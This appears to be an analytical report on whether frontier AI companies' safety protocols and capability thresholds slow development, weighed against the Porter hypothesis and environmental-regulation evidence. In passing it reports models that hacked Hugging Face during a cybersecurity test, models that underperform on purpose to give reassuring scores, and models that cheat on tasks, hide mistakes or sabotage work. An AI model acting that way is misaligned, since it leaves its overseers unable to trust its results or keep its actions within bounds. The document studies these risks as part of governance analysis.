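# Do Pre-Committed Safety Protocols Speed Up or Slow Down Frontier AI Development?

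## What a pre-committed safety protocol is, and how to tell whether it slows development

A pre-committed safety protocol is a written procedure in which an AI company specifies, before it knows any results, which safety checks a model must go through, which results trigger action, and what that action is. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to write and publish such protocols, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

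People disagree about whether such protocols slow frontier development. Tests take staff, computing power and calendar time, so you would expect a company with a protocol to finish later than one without. But a company that settles its tests early may find faults while they are still easy to fix, and avoid a new argument over each model. The Porter hypothesis in economics is a broader version of this idea. It holds that well-designed regulation can prompt innovation that offsets some or all of its cost. People disagree partly about the facts, and partly because they time different things or compare the protocol with different alternatives.

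### Between training and release

A company makes a frontier model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on large computing clusters. In post-training, engineers train it to be a useful assistant or agent, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and finished tasks. Staff then start using the model, often to write code and run experiments for its successor. Finally, the company releases it to customers.

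OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes safety work that includes aligning models to human preferences during post-training, red-teaming them (paying people to attack a model and find its weaknesses), and testing for dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and autonomous action. A company could do all of this without a protocol, but a protocol makes some of it a condition for continuing development or deployment. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that all three named conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fell short. It also found that testing typically came before deployment, during training and after deployment.

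### Thresholds, tests, safeguards and deciders

Most protocols set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model may have reached them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. High can therefore delay a product launch, while Critical can also delay the research itself. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

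OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, has the most explicit account of how a company decides that a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI commits in advance to a set of automated tests and to the scores that may indicate a new risk tier, but not to the final decision. After a high score, staff look at further evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, and reach what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold merely because it could not rule that out.

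Executives make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects part of the board. They need approval from both bodies only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

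Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research and development. Anthropic counts the research threshold as met if models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier pace for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. Twice the pace means two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall, then a year at twice the pace brings an 81-fold gain (nine times nine).

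Companies have been moving from lists of controls towards safety cases to set out what must happen at a threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. A checklist for a biology risk might require a particular filter on the model's answers, whereas a safety case lets the developer choose the safeguards but requires evidence that the filter, access rules and monitoring together keep the risk acceptably low. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to whether a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier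 reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and as harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to pre-approve them. It now calls specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks for a strong argument instead. This flexibility spares a company from running obsolete tests, but it also gives up some of the speed of a fixed rule, because the people preparing the argument can no longer know exactly what will satisfy the people judging it.

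### How far the companies have bound themselves

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

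Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival is near one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when rivals are close and even one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic may still choose to pause in that case, as it made explicit in an April revision (Anthropic, 2026), but it has not committed to doing so.

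OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, issued in April 2025, similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its own adherence might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. The September 2025 version of its framework makes general release of a model at one of its "Critical Capability Levels" depend on a safety case that its internal governance bodies find adequate, and asks for similar review before some large-scale internal uses.

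The simplest way for a company to escape its protocol is to change the text. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its protocol since 2023, five of them in 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Some revision is unavoidable because the field moves so fast, and Anthropic at least has to get its board's approval and publish the differences. Still, a commitment is weaker if the company can change a threshold when it is close to reaching it.

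In a stock-market filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated research threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) lists what the policy then requires: fuller logging of AI development work, ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and reports open to outside review. The list does not include an automatic halt. It was also unclear when Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Five days before the filing, METR said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible the company's July 15 models had already done so, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

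### What the law requires

These protocols were all voluntary until recently. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Each company chooses its own thresholds, but the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar design and takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, companies can choose to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. They must comply with the Act whether or not they sign, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

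CSIS found the same core in these texts: a safety framework, its publication in at least redacted form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ on outside checks. Lawmakers removed mandatory third-party evaluation from both S.B. 53 and RAISE before the final texts, while Illinois kept it in S.B. 315, which it had approved by June 2026. The federal government had only a voluntary scheme, under which companies could give it access to models before release. Anthropic's chief executive proposed going much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law with required risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on speed.

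Companies have kept their more demanding promises largely outside legally enforceable documents. OpenAI's legal filing in California is the Frontier Governance Framework, which applies to released models and only in some cases to models used internally. Its rule about safeguards during development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says is for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise handles S.B. 53 in separate compliance documents. The law therefore constrains public release more than training, where a delay would slow the frontier most.

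### What to measure, and against what

The simplest measure of a protocol is its compliance cost, which is the staff, computing power and money needed to meet the rule, excluding the cost of any delay. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing power. That is a large overhead, but it does not necessarily delay development. It does if computing power is the resource in short supply, because chips that monitor one experiment cannot run another.

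A safety review delays a launch only if it lengthens the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets a project's finishing date. If a three-week review runs alongside two weeks of other launch preparations, it postpones the launch by one week. A review can also save time by catching a fault early, which spares the company from retraining, repairing or withdrawing the model later. This avoided rework is hard to observe because the failure never happened, so counting only delays will make any protocol look worse than it is.

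A delay also has to be measured to a particular milestone, such as when the company has trained a more capable model, when its staff can work with that model, or when the public can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly describes separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment. The company has also begun to treat the pace of research as a policy question separate from the release of dangerous models, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

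Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, gives it to its researchers in April, and plans to release it in May, but its protocol delays the release until July so engineers can strengthen a filter against misuse. The company loses two months of sales. If its researchers keep the model throughout, work on its successor continues as before and may even speed up, because computing power that would have served customers is free for experiments. A hold on general release, like the one described in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), directly delays only the release. It can slow training later if lost revenue means fewer chips. Counting product launches would therefore make the company look slow even if its research continued at the same pace.

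The remaining choice is what to compare the protocol with. A company might do no review, releasing the model when it works. It might improvise, deciding on the tests and the pass mark after the model exists and the questions have come up. Or it might follow a fixed review. A simple sum shows how much hangs on this:

*expected delay = (length of review − time that overlaps with other work) − (chance of catching a fault early × time saved by catching it)*

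This holds whenever the review lasts longer than the overlap; a shorter review adds nothing to the first bracket. In an invented example, a fixed review lasts three weeks, two of which overlap with other work, and has a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that would otherwise cause a six-week delay. Its expected delay compared with no review is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4 weeks. An improvised review has the same overlap and is just as good at finding faults, but it lasts five weeks because managers spend two of them arguing about which results would be bad enough to matter. Its expected delay is 2.4 weeks. The fixed protocol therefore slows the company slightly compared with no review but saves two weeks compared with an improvised one. If the chance of catching such a fault were one in five, the fixed review would also be faster than no review, by 0.2 weeks.

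The fair comparison depends on what the company would otherwise have done. The large developers that S.B. 53 covers can no longer lawfully skip review altogether, so their practical choice is how much of the review to settle beforehand.

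## Why a binding rule might pay for itself, and why economists doubted it

In 1991, the Harvard economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules often help a country's companies compete with foreign rivals. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) recounts that almost every economist then believed the opposite. They reasoned that if a factory spends money on cleaning its smoke, it has less to spend on making goods, so its profits should fall. Porter and Claas van der Linde, of the University of St. Gallen, gave a fuller version of Porter's argument in 1995, and people now use it in debates about AI.

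### From waste to advantage

Porter and van der Linde observed that pollution is often waste. A chemical plant has paid for whatever leaves through its chimney, so heavy emissions can mean it is using its materials badly. Managers may overlook this because they are watching output and sales. A rule forces the company to measure its emissions and look for ways to cut them, and its engineers may discover that they can buy less of an expensive chemical or pay less for waste disposal. Porter and van der Linde called these gains "innovation offsets".

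A rule can also encourage innovation by making cleaner equipment a safer investment, because the company knows it will need the equipment. It puts pressure on managers who would rather leave things as they are. It also stops any one competitor from gaining ground by putting off the expense while the industry adapts.

A company that faces the rule early gains an advantage over foreign rivals only if their countries later pass similar rules. By then, the company has had time to find cheaper methods and perhaps patent them, while its rivals must start learning or buy the technology. If those countries never pass similar rules, only the company's own savings can offset its costs.

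Porter and van der Linde claimed that innovation could "partially or more than fully offset" the cost of complying. With a partial offset, a company that spends $100 million to comply with a rule and saves $60 million as a result is still $40 million worse off. They also admitted that innovation cannot always cover the cost, especially in the short term, before companies have learned to comply cheaply. This is a serious qualification for frontier AI, where a company may replace a model before that learning has lowered its compliance costs enough.

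### The weak, narrow and strong versions

In 1997, the economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer separated three claims that people had been treating as one. The weak version is that regulation increases innovation aimed at complying with it. The narrow version is that rules that set a goal and leave the method open produce more innovation than rules that prescribe the method. The strong version is that the innovation saves or earns a company more than the company spends on complying.

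Only the strong version implies that a rule pays for itself. Suppose a law makes an AI company test whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon, and the company assigns 50 engineers to invent better tests. That would fit the weak version, even if complying with the law bankrupted the company. But those engineers might otherwise have made training cheaper, so the company would have more safety innovation and less innovation of other kinds.

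The narrow version matters for how a company or legislature should write a protocol. A safety case should leave more room for invention than a list of required filters, because the developer chooses the safeguards. Ambec and colleagues stress that Porter particularly favoured economic instruments, such as pollution taxes and tradable permits, and made his claim only for well-designed rules. That limit makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can always say that a costly rule was badly designed.

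### The objection

Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied to Porter and van der Linde in 1995. They argued that if a cleaner process really saved money, a profit-seeking company would have adopted it without being told to. The logic is simple enough to write down. Let A be the set of all the plans open to a company, and R the smaller set that a rule permits. Since every plan in R is also in A,

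*highest profit in R ≤ highest profit in A*

The rule cannot raise the company's profit. If the company's best plan is already in R, the rule changes nothing, and if it is not, the company has to switch to a plan it had passed over. By the same reasoning, an AI company that would save money by testing its models for sabotage can run those tests today without a law or a written protocol.

The inequality itself is indisputable, so a defender of the strong version has to reject either the assumption that the company was already choosing its most profitable plan or the assumption that the rule does not change how much each plan earns. The second assumption can fail when the rule also binds the company's rivals or changes what its customers believe.

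Porter rejected the first assumption, calling the belief that firms always make the best choice "Panglossian." But he also had to explain why a regulator, who knows the business less well, would do any better than managers who miss opportunities. He answered that a rule makes the company look for the savings itself, and that regulators can spread information about what has worked elsewhere. An AI company that writes its own protocol avoids part of the problem of regulators knowing less, since the people choosing the tests already know the technology.

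The objection concerns profit, which can fall even when speed or productivity rises. In a 1999 model by Anastasios Xepapadeas and Aart de Zeeuw, a pollution tax led companies to retire old equipment, which raised their average productivity but lowered their profits. Similarly, a safety protocol could shorten an AI company's development time but cost more than the saved time was worth.

### Four failures that a rule could correct

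Economists have since built models in which the strong version can hold. Each model depends on a problem that a rule would fix, so for AI the question is whether frontier companies have the same problem.

**Short-sighted managers.** In a 2006 model by Stefan Ambec and Philippe Barla, a manager puts too much weight on the present and keeps postponing profitable investments. Suppose better monitoring of AI experiments takes 10 weeks of engineering time and later saves 15, and the manager counts everything in the future at 60% of its value. The saving then feels like 9 weeks, less than the 10 weeks of work, so the manager does not start today. Starting next quarter looks attractive because the manager now discounts the work as well as the saving (0.6 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = 3 weeks). When next quarter comes, the work is immediate again, and the manager postpones it again unless there is a deadline.

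This seems plausible at an AI company, where there is always another launch coming. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed only after its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Earlier monitoring might have spared OpenAI a good deal of trouble. But neglecting monitoring isn't always short-sighted. If the first company to launch wins the customers, hurrying may be profitable, in which case a rule that prevents it will cost the company money. A voluntary protocol also does little to prevent procrastination, because the managers who want to postpone the work can often change the deadline.

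Ambec and Barla described a different problem in 2002. A manager who runs a research project on cleaner technology knows better than the company's owners how well it has turned out, and can hold out for a bonus before putting the results to use. If the law requires the technology anyway, the manager loses that bargaining power and the owners keep the money.

AI companies probably do not have this exact problem with bonuses, but they do have a similar information gap. The team that builds a model knows its weak points better than the executives who approve its release, and has a reason to play them down. If the company chooses the tests beforehand and sends the scores to a separate safety group, the team will find that harder. A company can get this benefit without a law, but someone other than the product team has to run the tests, or at least check how the team ran them. A model that does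 badly on purpose, or a team that tests it carelessly, would produce reassuring scores and leave the executives no better informed.

When competitors can copy an invention, companies invest too little in inventing. Robert Mohr showed in 2001 how a rule could solve this problem for a whole industry. Suppose two AI companies can each spend $10 million to develop a safety method, and each method is worth $7 million to each company. A company that invests alone loses $3 million while its rival gains $7 million, so neither invests. If a rule makes both invest and they develop different methods, each gets $14 million in value for $10 million, a gain of $4 million.

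Of the four failures, this one fits AI safety research best. Companies publish much of their safety work, staff move between them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both wrote safety protocols after Anthropic published the first. But the rule has to bind both companies, because a company that adopts a protocol alone loses $3 million. The example also assumes that the methods are worth something to the companies. Preventing a pandemic is worth a great deal to the public, but a developer earns very little from it.

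George Akerlof showed in 1970 that sellers of good used cars may leave the market when buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. In the Porter literature, a 2009 model by Francisco André and colleagues describes a related coordination problem, in which each firm hesitates to raise its environmental quality alone. A minimum standard can then leave every firm better off. Suppose customers would pay an extra $5 for an AI service they knew was safe, and safety costs $2 to provide. If customers cannot check, they will not pay the extra $5, and no company will spend the $2. A trusted standard could earn each company $3, if competition does not push the price back down.

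Customers can see whether a model writes good code, but they can hardly check whether it would sabotage a project in rare circumstances. Anthropic has tried to make safety a selling point, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the company's aim as a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei compares outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Similarly, a safety standard does little to reassure customers if a company can fail it and keep selling. Even a trusted standard brings in money only for risks that customers care about, and the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus are mostly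 people who never bought the product.

A single company could therefore use its own protocol to correct short-sightedness or poor information. To deal with spillovers, it needs its rivals to be bound by the same rule. This is mostly true of hidden quality too, unless an outside body can convincingly certify one company's models.

### How the argument reached AI

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri applied this kind of reasoning to AI in August 2025. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks what the article calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief rests on three premises: that a lead in AI will last, that oversight slows innovation substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri rejects all three. The reply to the second is where Porter comes in, and it needs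 four steps to work:

1. An AI company will have to answer for safety one way or another, through rules set beforehand or through lawsuits and enforcement afterwards.
2. It can plan for a clear rule, but it cannot plan for a court decision that nobody has made yet.
3. Planning lets it develop more smoothly and makes it more attractive to investors.
4. These benefits are larger than the cost of complying.

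The first step is fairly safe to accept in places that already regulate frontier AI. The second is reasonable too, although a clear rule reduces a company's uncertainty only if it replaces lawsuits. Otherwise the company could pay for both compliance and litigation. On the third, Abiri writes that companies report faster development under well-designed governance, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. But companies that like their governance systems may be the most willing to talk about them, and investors may choose a regulated market because it is large and rich.

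The fourth step is the weakest. Abiri cites Porter and van der Linde, along with a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. The review is good evidence against the idea that rules ruin companies, but it does not show that rules usually make companies better off. Abiri is careful to say only that deregulation "quite often" slows innovation.

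Abiri's best-known example is the car industry, where environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", the American and Chinese electric carmakers. If so, the rules helped companies that specialised in the new technology. Older carmakers had to redesign their products, and some paid Tesla for regulatory credits. A rule can therefore make an industry more innovative while its established companies lose money, so Porter's hypothesis does not guarantee that an established AI company would benefit.

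In September 2026, the writer Venkatesh Rao took the claim about speed further in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. Rao (2026) sums it up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", a play on the military saying that slow is smooth and smooth is fast. Soldiers who rush a drill fumble it and have to start again. The same can happen in AI development, but only where mistakes take a long time to fix. Extra checks may well save time if they catch a fault that would have forced the company to retrain the model, but not if they catch one that engineers could have fixed in an afternoon.

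Other supporters of pacing make more modest claims that are easy to confuse with Rao's. *should we pace ai self improvement*, a guest post on Noahpinion from the Institute for Progress, suggests that with enough preparation AI might advance faster than it does today while people manage the risks. thezvi reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball similarly has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still faster than today's. Both could be true even if a rule slows development. If AI would otherwise improve at four times today's pace and a rule holds it to twice today's pace, progress is faster than today but half as fast as it would have been.

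### The case that OpenAI and Google made

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google advised the US government on its planned AI strategy. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google, as quoted by Abiri, described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Both companies also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

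Their case does not depend on managers being perfectly rational. An American rule takes staff, computing power and time from American companies but not from Chinese competitors, which don't have to follow it. An American company may well find savings it had overlooked, but these have to make up for any customers and influence it loses in the meantime. Reviews lasting a few weeks would matter little to a company with a five-year lead but a great deal to one with a two-month lead. They would matter even more if better models speed up AI research, because the leading company could use its model to pull further ahead.

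This is a good answer to the arguments about spillovers and hidden quality, since both are strongest when the same rule binds all the main competitors. In some models, a country gains by regulating only its own companies. Ambec and colleagues cite a 1996 model by David Simpson and Robert Bradford in which stricter environmental rules give a domestic industry a strategic advantage when only a few firms compete. But that result depends on how the firms respond to one another, and a government could not count on it in AI.

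Abiri's main reply is that leads in AI do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up oversight gets only a brief advantage. The same figures could equally support OpenAI and Google, because a three-month delay erases a three-month lead. The disagreement is about what a company can do with a short lead. If it can automate its research or lock in customers before anyone catches up, a short delay could do it great harm. If competitors soon catch up regardless, the company loses little from the delay beyond some months of revenue.

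The two sides disagree less about regulatory certainty, meaning how well a company can predict what a rule will require, when regulators will decide and whether the rule will last. A company that asks for one federal standard in place of many state laws accepts that predictable rules are worth having. It may still want a lenient standard, and the submissions were lobbying documents from companies that would save money under lighter rules.

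Industry opinion has since shifted toward slowing down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that voluntary slowdowns should become common until companies have shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Amodei now wants companies to slow down too. Both cite safety, and neither promises that slowing down will make their companies faster. Companies may also have commercial reasons to support a slowdown. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that extra time would be strategically useful to the frontier developers even if their concerns are sincere.

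### Where AI safety differs from pollution

Porter's savings came from pollution being waste, and only some AI risks are like that. A model that cheats on its tasks or hides its mistakes is both dangerous and a bad product, so a company that fixes the problem may get something it can sell. Preventing people from using a model to make a biological weapon removes no comparable waste, and it means paying for filters that will sometimes block harmless questions from biologists. If the strong version holds anywhere in AI, it is more likely to hold for reliability and control than for misuse.

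An AI company often cannot separate the danger from its product, whereas a steel mill can usually sell the same steel after cleaning up its smoke. For example, a model's ability to find security flaws is useful both to customers who want to fix them and to criminals who want to exploit them, so a company that removes the ability to reduce the risk also loses sales. The company can try to limit access to trusted customers, but then it has to spend money deciding whom to trust.

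Regulators can also measure pollution, so they can tax each tonne of sulphur dioxide and let every factory find its own way to emit less, which is the kind of flexible rule Porter preferred. AI safety has no comparable unit. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgements, and thinks an industry standard for them will be hard to write. This is a particular problem for the narrow version, because leaving the method open encourages invention only if companies can tell what they are supposed to achieve. A vague goal could also give them the uncertainty that a rule was meant to remove.

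A more measurable target can go wrong in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, as a possible basis for limiting the pace of AI. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but very different capability scores, 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, so a limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to get more out of that method, which has safety problems of its own. Companies would innovate in response, but much of their effort could go into making more powerful models without breaking the rule.

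## Do rules produce innovation? Studies of the weak and narrow Porter hypotheses

Economists have tested the Porter hypothesis mainly on environmental rules, which have existed long enough to provide plenty of data. To test the weak version, they examine whether stricter rules lead companies to do more research or file more patents. Most studies find that they do, but the effect is often small and depends a good deal on what the researchers measure.

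### Research budgets and patents

Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, the 1997 paper that separated the three versions, also ran one of the first statistical tests. They followed American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991 and used each industry's spending on pollution control as a measure of how strict its rules were. In simplified form, their main result was

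*log(research spending) = 0.15 × log(last year's pollution-control spending) + other terms*

The other terms control for industry size, government research funding, and anything specific to the industry or the year. The 0.15 means that when an industry's pollution-control spending rose by 10%, its research spending was about 1.5% higher the following year.

When Jaffe and Palmer left out the term that accounts for differences between industries, the relationship between pollution-control costs and research turned negative. Industries with high pollution-control costs tend to be low-tech ones that do little research regardless of regulation. The positive result appears only when you compare each industry with itself over time. Comparisons between AI companies with strict protocols and companies with none will have the same problem, since the companies differ in many other ways. The effect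 also varied across the 24 industries. Research rose clearly in about a third of them and fell in fabricated metals.

Using the same method, however, Jaffe and Palmer found no detectable link between pollution-control spending and the number of successful patent applications. The extra research may have been unproductive, or it may have helped companies comply without producing anything they could patent. The patent data were also crude. The patent office sorts inventions by technology, so a fuel-injection controller invented by General Motors would probably count towards the electronics industry. And because Jaffe and Palmer counted patents of every kind, a rise in the few that concern pollution could easily go unnoticed in the total. Researchers who counted only environmental patents, such as Smita Brunnermeier and Mark Cohen in 2003, did find a small increase.

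In 2003 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sent questionnaires to almost 17,000 factories in seven countries and got 4,144 back. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011) used the answers to test all three versions of the hypothesis. It measured innovation by whether a factory had a research budget specifically for environmental matters, which only 9.3% did. Factories whose managers described their environmental rules as very strict were about 3.7 percentage points more likely to have such a budget than factories under moderately strict rules, and those whose managers described the rules as lax were less likely to have one.

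Lanoie and colleagues called this strong support for the weak version. That seems fair for the direction of the effect, but the survey is a poor measure of its size because it counts a token budget the same as a large laboratory. The survey also relied on managers' own judgments of how strict the rules were. A manager who already runs an environmental research project probably knows more about the rules and may be more inclined to call them strict. If so, part of the link would come from research raising perceived strictness.

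The European carbon market offers a cleaner comparison. Since 2005, power stations and factories in the scheme have needed a tradable permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. To keep administrative costs down, the EU included only installations above a certain size, so two similar companies could face different rules because one ran a slightly larger boiler. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) matched 3,428 regulated companies with 4,373 unregulated ones that were in the same countries and industries and had similar sales, ages and patent records, then compared how each group's patenting changed between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009.

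The regulated companies filed 316 low-carbon patents in the second period. Calel and Dechezleprêtre estimate that they would have filed 232 without the carbon market, which implies that it added 84, an increase of 36%. When they extended the estimate to all 5,568 regulated companies in their data, they got 183 extra patents, an increase of 9.1%. Low-carbon patenting was growing quickly across Europe at the time, and the carbon market accounts for only about 2% of that growth. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no compelling sign of a response among companies that had previously filed patents jointly with regulated ones and might have sold them new technology.

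This is the best evidence here that a rule caused innovation, though it is less solid than the 36% figure suggests. The main estimate equals two extra patents per company, before allowing for the many companies that filed none. When Calel and Dechezleprêtre used comparison companies from four European countries that had not joined the scheme at its launch, the estimate fell to one. With American companies it was minus one, and the margin of error included zero. The researchers did not think these checks overturned the main result, but the checks make the exact size of the effect doubtful.

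Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation. Abiri writes that a meta-analysis of 58 international studies confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation rather than suppress it", but cites a 2018 paper by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb. That paper covered 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness. Abiri seems to have meant Zhang and colleagues' paper, which matches both the number of studies and the finding.

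The mistake matters because Abiri then cites Cohen and Tubb for the claim that innovation more than offsets the cost of compliance. Zhang and colleagues measured only green innovation, so their result supports the weak version of the hypothesis but does not test the strong one.

### Do flexible rules work better?

The usual argument for the narrow version is that a factory taxed on every tonne it emits always has a reason to look for better technology, because each further cut saves it money. Under a fixed emissions limit, the factory no longer has that reason once it has met the limit. If the rule also names the equipment, the factory can simply buy it.

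Lanoie and colleagues found some support for this. Factories whose managers considered performance standards important were more likely to have an environmental research budget. These standards set a limit and leave the method open. Technology standards, which prescribe the method, made no clear difference. But pollution taxes made no clear difference either, though they should have had the largest effect if the argument is right. Lanoie and colleagues suggest the taxes were too rare and too low to matter. That is plausible, but it means the survey could not really test the instrument Porter preferred.

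Herzer (2025) found only five earlier studies of the narrow version, including one by Lanoie and colleagues, and their results conflict. Fabrizi and colleagues (2018) found that market-based policies increased green patents in European countries, while other policies mostly had no clear effect. Hassan and Rousselière (2022) found the reverse, as did another 2022 paper. Prokop and colleagues (2023) found that strict market-based policies were associated with fewer green patents.

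Some of this conflict comes from how the researchers sorted the policies. The last four studies all used a 2014 OECD index that scores how strict countries' environmental policies are. Its market-based part included feed-in tariffs, which guarantee producers of renewable energy a good price. Its other part included government funding for clean energy research. A country that gave its laboratories more money would seem to have stricter prescriptive rules, and if those laboratories filed more patents, researchers would attribute the increase to the rules. The patent counts also included public-sector inventions, although Porter's argument is about private companies.

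The OECD revised the index in 2022 and put both kinds of support in a separate category. Herzer used the new version and measured innovation by private companies' spending on environmental research.

| Study | Flexible policies | Other policies | Measure of innovation | What went with more innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanoie and colleagues | Taxes, performance standards | Technology standards | Having an environmental research budget | Performance standards |
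| Fabrizi and colleagues | Taxes, permit trading, feed-in tariffs | Standards, public research funding | Green patents | Flexible policies |
| Hassan and Rousselière | Same | Same | Green patents | Other policies |
| Prokop and colleagues | Same | Same | Green patents | Other policies |
| Herzer | Taxes, permit trading | Emission limits and standards | Private spending on environmental research | Flexible policies |

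Herzer found that when a country's market-based policies became one point stricter on the 0-to-6 index, its companies spent about 38% more on environmental research. Emission limits and standards had no clear effect. The result held when Herzer added or removed control variables, used a shorter period, or related spending to the previous year's policies.

The sorting and the measure of innovation are better than in the earlier work, but the data are limited. Herzer had 176 observations from 14 countries between 1990 and 2015, with only one or a few years of data for some countries. The United States, Germany, Japan, France and Britain are missing, so the sample leaves out a large part of the world's industrial research. Governments may also introduce carbon taxes when their companies are already investing in clean technology. Herzer tried to correct for this statistically, but a sample of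 14 countries limits how well that can be done.

Herzer also classes performance standards as non-market policies, whereas Lanoie and colleagues class them as flexible. The two studies can therefore both support the narrow version but support different rules. Lanoie and colleagues would recommend a performance standard over a technology standard, and Herzer's results favour a tax over either.

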